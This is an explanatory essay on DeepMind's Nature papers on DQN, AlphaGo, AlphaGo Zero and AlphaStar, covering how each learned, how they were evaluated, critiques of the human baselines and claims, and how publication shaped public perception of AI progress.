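# DeepMind's game-playing papers in Nature: DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar

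## How did one program learn 49 Atari games from pixels and score?

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. It became known for programs that learn to play games, and published four papers on them in the scientific journal *Nature* between 2015 and 2019. The papers cover DQN, which plays video games for the Atari 2600 console (February 2015), AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (January 2016), AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games to copy (October 2017), and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II (October 2019).

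All four programs learned at least partly by reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward. In an Atari game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a setting of the joystick and fire button, and the reward is the change in the score. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and the points may arrive long after the action that earned them.

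A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. A value function estimates how much future reward a situation is worth. A Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes a particular action in that situation and acts well afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one. Both estimates give later rewards less weight, multiplying each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. DQN's factor is 0.99, so a point 100 steps ahead, which is less than seven seconds at its 15 decisions a second, is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

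### From the screen to a Q-value

DQN stands for deep Q-network, a multi-layer neural network that estimates Q-values. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes how it gets from picture to action. The program first turns each screen into a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, then stacks the four most recent images, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes through three convolutional layers, which use small filters to pick out local patterns, and then through a layer of 512 units. The last layer outputs a Q-value for each of the game's 4 to 18 available actions.

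The agent usually takes the action with the highest output, but it sometimes acts at random to try actions whose value it has not yet learned. Every action is random at the start of training, and the share gradually falls to one in ten over the first million frames.

Learning rests on a simple consistency condition, the Bellman equation. If the Q-values are right, the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. DQN treats the second quantity as a target and adjusts its weights to bring the first closer to it:

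target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

loss = average of (target − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation and γ the discount factor. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The weights of the network in training are θ, and those of an older copy are θ⁻. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1, the best Q-value in the next situation is 5, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network predicted 5, it was off by 0.95, and the update changes its weights slightly to reduce this error. If the game ends at that step, there is no next situation, so the target is just the reward of 1.

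This procedure, Q-learning, was more than twenty years old by then. It works reliably when a program can keep a separate table entry for every situation, but Atari has too many possible screens for that. Neural networks can generalise across situations, but they made the learning unstable. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a lecture at Duke University, recalls that the backgammon program TD-Gammon had combined reinforcement learning with a neural network in 1992, and that for 20 years people who tried the combination on other problems often ended up with bad policies or with weights that grew without bound.

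Mnih and colleagues trace the trouble to several causes. Successive screens are nearly identical, so the network trains on long runs of very similar examples. Small changes in the Q-values can also change the agent's preferred action, which changes the data it trains on. If "left" has the highest value, most of the new examples soon come from the left-hand side of the screen. Finally, the network computes its own targets. In the example above, an update that raises the prediction from 5 to 5.2 may well raise the next situation's best value to 5.2 too. The target is then about 6.15, and the error is as large as before.

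DQN addresses the first two problems with experience replay. It stores the last million steps of play and trains on random batches of 32 of them, so each batch mixes moments from many different playthroughs and many earlier versions of the agent's policy. To keep the targets from running away, DQN computes them with the older copy of the network, called the target network, and updates that copy to the current weights only every 10,000 steps. Between updates, the target in the example stays at 5.95 while the prediction catches up.

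Replay was an older technique, and DeepMind had already used it on Atari. In a 2013 workshop paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a smaller network on seven games, using replay but no separate target network. It outscored earlier learning methods on six of the seven and beat an expert human on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

The *Nature* paper measures what each device contributes by switching it off. The scores below come from shorter training runs on five games.

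| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay raises scores more than the target network does in four of the games, though not in Seaquest, and using both gives the highest score in every game tested. Even with both, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) found in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that the agent's skill could still drop sharply in the middle of training. DeepMind dealt with this by saving the weights that had scored best and using those.

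### What the test measured

DeepMind used the same network design, learning procedure and hyperparameters (values set by hand, such as the discount factor) for all 49 games, but trained a new network for each one. It chose the hyperparameters through informal trials on five of the games. DQN is a general agent, one that can learn or perform many tasks without redesign, only in the sense that the same design and procedure work for many games. As Hanna reminds students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong.

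Each network trained on about 38 days' worth of play. The paper reports this as 50 million frames, which matches 38 days only if it counts just the one frame in four on which the agent made a decision. The console produced 200 million frames in total. In the test, each network played its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time. A professional games tester, playing without sound, practiced each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times with the same time limit.

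DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, although those methods had more built-in knowledge of how Atari graphics work. For the comparison with the tester the paper uses a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play thus gets 0% and the tester 100%. If random play earns 200 points in some game and the tester earns 1,200, an agent with 950 points gets 75%. The paper sets its threshold for "human-level" at 75%, and DQN reached it on 29 of the 49 games. DQN equalled or beat the tester on 23 games, a little under half, according to the paper's scores as reprinted in Daley and Amato's *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021).

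The result has held up well. Daley and Amato retrained DQN on all 49 games with faster code and reached the 75% threshold on 33. They also point out that both sets of scores come from a single training run per game, so the exact count is not very reliable.

The percentages also need careful reading, because a small gap between the tester and random play can inflate them. In Boxing the tester scored 4.3, random play 0.1 and DQN 71.8, which comes to 1,707%. In Video Pinball the tester did only 6% better than random play, and DQN's score comes to over 2,500%. Outliers like these make averages over games close to meaningless, and medians depend on how the games begin. DQN's median over the 49 games is about 94% under the paper's own procedure. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) reports a median of 48% on a test that starts games from positions human players had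 reached, so that a network cannot rely on a memorised opening.

DQN learned some games far better than others. In Breakout, the player bats a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN learned to dig a tunnel around one side of the wall so that the ball got behind it and destroyed bricks from above, and it averaged 401 points to the tester's 32. The network's predicted value rose from about 17 to about 21 just before the ball broke through, which suggests some anticipation. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, traps and keys, DQN scored zero. Breakout gives points as soon as a brick is hit, so even random play produces something to learn from. Montezuma's Revenge gives no points until the player has made a long series of correct moves. An agent that explores by occasional random actions almost never completes that series, so it gets no reward and all its targets stay near zero.

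### Three objections

*From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's public account of the work (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), called DQN the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" that could handle such varied tasks from raw pixels. Critics mostly accepted the scores but doubted how much could be inferred from them about learning.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake and colleagues, 2016) compared how much practice DQN and the human tester had. DQN had about 924 hours of play per game, almost 500 times the tester's two, and replay went over each moment about eight more times. Even so, it stayed under 10% of the tester's level on Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the tester's average within 15 to 20 minutes. Improved versions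 of DQN reached 83% and then 96% on Frostbite, but they still needed hundreds of hours. After two hours, the version whose learning curve is available was barely better than random.

One reviewer of their draft objected that the comparison is unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite already knowing about objects, falling and cold water, while DQN starts from nothing. The authors agreed, and said this was their point. I think they are right that the gap shows DQN lacks the knowledge people bring to a new game, but it doesn't show whether a network could acquire that knowledge from other training.

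In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents trained on ordinary Breakout could still play after small changes to the game. They moved the paddle, put a wall in the middle of the screen or added a second ball, changes that hardly trouble a person. The skill of A3C, a later DeepMind agent, did not transfer to the altered games, while that of their own program did. Their program had an advantage, because it received a list of the objects on the screen, while A3C received only pixels. They did not test DQN, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about it. Still, A3C's failure suggests that an agent can score highly at Breakout with a very narrow grasp of the game.

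*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) criticized the human baseline because two hours of practice is not enough to make a tester an expert. On DeepMind's scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. The paper rescaled the scores so that the world record counted as 100%, removed the time limit and tested an improved descendant of DQN. That agent's median score was 3.1%, and it beat the record on 4 of 58 games. A world record is far above what people ordinarily mean by human level, but the result does rule out describing these agents as "superhuman" in 2019.

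They also found a cause in DQN's design, which capped every positive reward at 1 during training because scores differ so much between games. In Bowling, a run of ten strikes brings one large reward, but the cap made it count no more than a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

### Atari after DQN

Scores rose quickly. In November 2015, nine months after the *Nature* paper, Schaul and colleagues raised the median score from 48% to 106% just by replaying surprising experiences more often. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games in what had become the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 401 for DQN, 790 for Agent57 and 864 for MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the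 game.

Agent57 was still measured against the 2015 human baseline, which it passed on all 57 Atari games, but its training strengthened the complaint that these programs need far more practice than people do. It trained on up to 100 billion frames per game, which *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) converts into 52.7 years of uninterrupted play, longer than Atari games had existed.

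Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, directly addressed the exploration problem. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there, so it does not have to rediscover the way each time. This let it score far higher than DeepMind's tester on Montezuma's Revenge. An early version relied on the game responding identically to identical actions during training, which Toromanoff and colleagues considered unrealistic for most tasks.

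By 2026 a high Atari score is no longer news, and researchers use the games mainly as a convenient, familiar place to test ideas. DQN is still a baseline for new methods. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026), which changes how the target network is put together, beats the original method on 41 of 54 games. The weakness that Kansky and colleagues pointed to has outlasted the low scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on simplified versions of the games they were trained on and finds that their performance falls, while people cope with the changes. In one variant of the maze game Amidar, volunteers averaged 360 points, up from 115 in the original.

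## How did AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar learn to beat strong players?

DQN chooses each action without planning ahead. This is not enough for Go, where a move that looks sound can lose the game fifty moves later, so strong Go programs search through possible moves and replies.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. No computer can play out every possible sequence of moves in chess or Go to find the best one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates the number of sequences as b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of the game. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 10^123 sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about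 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360. Chess programs instead stop after a certain number of moves and score the position they have reached, but nobody had found a reliable way to score a Go position.

The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often than others and averages the results. They judged a position by counting wins in rollouts, which are quick, partly random games played from that position to the end. These programs reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks, a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge positions.

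### AlphaGo: imitation, self-play and search

DeepMind first trained the policy network by supervised learning to predict the human's next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy for the rollouts. It predicted only 24.2% of moves correctly, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the full network took 3 milliseconds.

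DeepMind then trained a copy of the network to win games rather than predict human moves. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made all its moves in that game slightly more likely, and after a loss, slightly less likely. Won games contain bad moves too, but over more than a million games these errors tend to average out. After one day of training, the new network won over 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

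DeepMind trained the value network last, to estimate from a single position who will win. It first used positions from the human games, but consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. (DQN had a similar problem with near-identical screens.) DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and took just one position from each. This gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising much.

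In a real game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each step down the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the move's number of visits, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1, move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.4 and 9 visits, and move B has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.3 and 1 visit. A scores 0.50 + 0.4/10 = 0.54, and B scores 0.45 + 0.3/2 = 0.60, so the simulation explores B even though A has the better average result. If B's average stays at 0.45, its score drops to 0.55 after its second visit and 0.525 after its third, and the search returns to A. In AlphaGo's full formula, c is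 5 times the square root of the total number of visits to the position, so a move's bonus grows while the search explores other moves.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it and a rollout plays the game out from there. AlphaGo averages the two results and updates Q for every move on the path with that average. When the search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

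Although self-play produced a stronger network, AlphaGo's search takes P from the network that imitates people, because AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. Self-play helped AlphaGo mainly by supplying the games used to train the value network.

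AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Its Elo rating was 2,890, while its nearest rival, Crazy Stone, had 1,929. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each player wins, and a gap of 230 points gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. AlphaGo's rating was 2,416 with rollouts but no value network, and 2,177 with the value network but no rollouts, so the value network, the new component, was weaker alone than rollouts. The combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that lacked one or the other, which suggests that the two methods make different mistakes.

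In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It won only 3–2 in five faster, informal games on the same days. The paper's conclusion that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players" went beyond this evidence, because Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional and the top rank is 9 dan. The claim held for a stronger version, which beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

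### AlphaGo Zero: search results as training targets

AlphaGo needed human games to start learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. AlphaGo Zero also uses no rollouts or handcrafted board features. A single network takes the stones on the board as input and outputs move probabilities, p, and a value, v.

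The method relies on the fact that a search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. DeepMind could therefore use the search's results as training targets. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

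loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, summed over all moves, is smallest when p equals π. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 but the search spent 60% of its visits there, training pushes the 0.2 towards 0.6. The third term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets for the next round of training.

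Two things helped keep the program from reinforcing its own mistakes as it trained on its own games. The rules of Go, not the network, determined who won each game. DeepMind also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program still tried moves to which the network gave low probabilities.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had itself beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The program still depended heavily on search. Its Elo rating was 5,185, but the network alone, playing its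 most probable move, was rated 3,055.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Some of the evidence supports them. DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network stayed better at predicting professional moves and the winners of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

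Much of AlphaGo Zero's gain over earlier versions came from its network design, not from learning without human data. DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and compared the resulting players. Switching to a residual network, whose shortcut connections make very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The total gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee Sedol was 1,446 points. The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of the effect of human games, because Master had the same architecture and learning algorithm. It still does not isolate that effect, since Master also kept the handcrafted features and the rollouts.

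In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus also disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He argued that its programmers had built in the rules of Go, the layout of the board and its symmetries, and above all the tree search, none of which the program learned. He pointed out that DQN was closer to a blank slate, since it had no built-in game rules or search. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

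DeepMind and Marcus agree on most of this. The paper's methods section lists the rules, the grid and the symmetries as knowledge the program uses, and DeepMind claims in the abstract only that the program uses no domain knowledge "beyond game rules". DeepMind did show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games or advice on strategy, and Marcus's objection doesn't refute that. It is a reason not to call the program "tabula rasa", or suggest that the method would work equally well elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero's search requires knowing exactly what position follows each move, which is possible for few problems outside board games.

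Later programs removed some of the built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero to master chess, shogi and Go, but without the symmetry tricks. MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, used a learned model of the game in place of the rules and matched AlphaZero's strength. MuZero still used a tree search that people had designed.

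### AlphaStar: a league of opponents

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. The game runs in real time, and players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so an opponent may be building an air force out of sight. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of steps.

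AlphaStar does not search ahead. Its network receives a list of visible units and has a memory that carries information from earlier in the game, such as a glimpse of an enemy building. DeepMind first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, after which it ranked above 84% of human players. DeepMind then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using winning as the main reward.

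Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft II because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without improving. Playing against all past versions prevents this cycling but wastes games on opponents the agent already beats. DeepMind therefore had the agent play difficult opponents more often. In the simplest form of its rule, an opponent that beats the agent 60% of the time is chosen six times as often as one that beats it 10% of the time.

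DeepMind also trained agents whose job was to find weaknesses. The league, as it called the whole group, had twelve agents in training:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), trained to beat everyone, including themselves and their past versions.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. A main exploiter can get by with a single trick, provided the main agents have no answer to it. The main agents then meet that trick in training and learn to counter it.
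- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of AlphaStar's agents as further opponents, and after 44 days the league contained almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among players that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. In a smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

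The same simplified setup, with one map and one race, shows how much AlphaStar owed to human players:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

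The agent trained without human data rated 418, below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Starting from imitation was not enough either, and most of the later gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. It will lose games when it first tries an air force, so reinforcement learning steers it away from aircraft before it learns to use them. Human games keep the agent trying such strategies. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, perhaps because its search could improve on the network's choices from the start. AlphaStar's method failed to learn StarCraft from scratch in 10 billion steps, but this doesn't prove that it is impossible.

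### Speed, and the online games

AlphaStar's first matches against professionals caused an argument about fairness. In December 2018, an early version beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's announcement the following month, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, and credited the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking.

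The average number of actions per minute was misleading. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at the fastest five-second bursts in each game. MaNa's came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where every action mattered. In all five of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at close to 500 actions per minute or more. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a player exceeding 400 to 450 in combat. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. Within days, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts were sometimes faster than both players'.

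Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose critique Boing Boing reported, suspected that AlphaStar had learned to click far more than necessary by imitating people, and that DeepMind had to allow a high click rate to accommodate the habit. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons, though it fits AlphaStar's bursts of clicking.

The early version also had the advantage of seeing every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. DeepMind built a version with a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019 by exploiting its poor handling of its units. The camera version had trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten him, so the camera may not be the main reason it lost.

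The complaint about AlphaStar's speed is much weaker against the version in the *Nature* paper. DeepMind gave that version a camera view and capped it at 22 actions per five seconds, according to a second post, also titled DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). Each of those actions can count as up to three on the game's counter. TLO judged the new conditions fair, though he was by then a co-author of the paper. Korzekwa looked at recordings of games that players believed were against AlphaStar and found peaks of about 380 actions per minute, which occurred outside combat.

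The final agents played under anonymous accounts on the game's official European server, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the program. They reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the agents won 61 of their 90 games. Each rating is based on only 30 games, so the differences between the races may be partly luck. In an earlier round of the test, the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games, when players noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games, and DeepMind began switching accounts.

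Anonymity made the test fairer but also easier in one respect, because an opponent who meets a stranger once cannot study its habits and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". In the recordings that Korzekwa watched, the suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes walled themselves into their own base or stuck with a plan that was clearly failing. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and was not close to world-champion level. DeepMind nevertheless considered the StarCraft challenge complete. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in Go programs far stronger than any human by training opponents specifically to look for them.

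## What did publication in Nature do to perceptions of AI progress?

*Nature* covers all of science, and its readers include journalists and officials as well as researchers. Most AI research appears at specialist conferences or online before peer review. Publishing in *Nature* gave DeepMind a much wider audience, but the effect on opinion is hard to isolate because other events drew attention to the same programs.

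Specialists had known DQN's main result for more than a year when *Nature* published it. The workshop paper on seven Atari games came out in December 2013, and Google bought DeepMind the following month. DeepMind submitted the longer paper to *Nature* on 10 July 2014. The journal accepted it on 16 January 2015 and printed it on 26 February, so it cannot have influenced Google's decision to buy the company.

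Publication in *Nature* brought DQN to the general public, under a title that claimed "human-level control" where the workshop paper's title had mentioned only "playing Atari". The journal put DQN on its cover and ran a commentary by the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf. In Google's announcement, Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that such a "domain general learning algorithm" would also help researchers make sense of large sets of data.

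DeepMind released DQN's source code for non-commercial use. It released game records but no code for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so other researchers had to rebuild the programs from the published descriptions.

### The secret match

AlphaGo played Fan Hui in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, but the public did not hear about the match until late January. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, was the referee. He describes the arrangements in a *British Go Journal* supplement introduced by the association's president, Diamond (2016). DeepMind told Manning what the job was only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Manning also played AlphaGo and lost by about 17 points, but he was not convinced it was of professional strength.

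DeepMind submitted the paper on 11 November. *Nature* accepted it on 5 January 2016 and published it online on 27 January. The journal asks authors not to seek press coverage before a paper appears, which explains the silence during those eleven weeks. Manning signed his agreement before there was a paper to submit, so the journal's policy doesn't explain that. *Nature* also lets authors post early versions of their papers online, but DeepMind didn't post one. DeepMind may have had competitors in mind, since Facebook was building a Go program at the same time.

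*Nature* was closer to the AlphaGo story than a journal usually is to the work it publishes. One of its editors, Tanguy Chouard, saw AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a month before DeepMind formally submitted the paper, and he later called the win a "historical milestone". This doesn't suggest that the reviewers were lenient, and AlphaGo's later results support the paper.

Experts took the AlphaGo paper seriously at once. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, collected reactions from AI researchers. One considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and thought it quite likely that "superhuman Go play is within reach".

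Go professionals who studied the five published games expected AlphaGo to lose to Lee Sedol. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games for the supplement, doubted that AlphaGo could play the world's best. According to the University of Toronto, where some of AlphaGo's developers had studied, professionals gave the program a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game. If the games were independent, even a 10 percent chance per game would give it less than a 1 percent chance of winning a best-of-five match.

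The professionals were judging AlphaGo as it played in October, but it trained for another five months before it faced Lee. Even DeepMind did not know how it would compare with a player of his strength. The delay between the October match and the paper therefore probably made the March result more surprising.

### Five games in Seoul

Lee Sedol played AlphaGo from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a $1 million prize and lost 4–1. DeepMind streamed the games live. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the audience at over 200 million but doesn't explain how DeepMind counted.

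Chouard watched the first game with Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, and reported on it for *Nature*. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes Hassabis passing his phone around to smiling Google executives three hours into the game. They could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning, which the public could not. Near the end, the professional commentator Michael Redmond still called the game "very close", while Hassabis shook his head. Lee resigned soon afterwards. Chouard had not known whom he wanted to win, but he found himself rooting for Lee.

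After the second game, Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia described the shock among Go players. Top professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory.

The second game also contained the match's most famous moment, AlphaGo's 37th move. Almost all commentators said that no human would have played it. DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, explains that this estimate came from the policy network trained to imitate strong players. Such a low probability gave the move almost no bonus in the search, so AlphaGo presumably chose it because the positions it led to kept scoring well. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely,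 AlphaGo is creative."

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) credits the journal for AlphaGo's fame, saying the program "burst into public consciousness" through the January paper. The magazine notes that it belongs to Springer Nature, which also publishes *Nature*. The paper did make the news, but when governments and the public gave a cause for their later reactions, they nearly always cited the match.

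### Was Go a decade away?

The abstract of the AlphaGo paper describes beating a human professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". News reports repeated the phrase, and in 2026 Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo had reached its milestone a decade before many experts thought possible.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that superhuman play at Go might take another ten years. Others expected it sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted that it would take five years at most.

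The history of Go programs in Diamond's supplement shows why the shorter forecasts were reasonable. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. The table gives the smallest handicap with which a program beat a professional on the full board.

| Year | Program | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 |
| 2009 | MoGo, Many Faces of Go | 7 |
| 2010–2011 | Zen | 6 |
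| 2012 | Zen | 4 |
| 2013 | Zen | 3 |

The handicap fell by about one stone a year, and a straight line through these results reaches zero in 2016. This is only a rough guide, because the professionals differed in strength and may not have taken exhibition games very seriously. Pessimists also had evidence from October 2015, the month of AlphaGo's secret match, when Zen lost 3–1 without a handicap to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a strong German amateur.

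Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, argued soon after the AlphaGo paper appeared that people should be slightly less surprised by it. He had publicly disputed Coulom's forecast before the result was known. He pointed out that nobody had rigorously surveyed experts, so the phrase "thought to be a decade away" was based on a few remarks. Go programs that used neural networks, including Facebook's and an experimental version of Zen, were already improving quickly in late 2015.

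Brundage also stressed the resources behind AlphaGo. It had a team of 15 to 20 people, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. Nobody could have predicted what a company like Google would achieve once it worked on Go by extending a trend based on small teams with modest computers.

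The new networks probably mattered as well as the hardware, since even AlphaGo's weakest configuration had a higher rating than Crazy Stone's 1,929. The record suggests that AlphaGo arrived a few years earlier than expected, and that the abstract presented one side of a disagreement as the general opinion.

Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the best-known survey of AI researchers from this period. The survey took place after the match, so it cannot establish what researchers had expected beforehand. It also covered a harder task. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The median answer was more than 15 years. AlphaGo Zero did not meet that condition because it trained on millions of practice games.

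The researchers' median forecast was that in about six years a program would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players using video of the screen. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level three years after the forecast. But it received a list of units instead of video, and no one had shown that it could beat the best players, so its result is not evidence that the forecast was too cautious.

### The later papers

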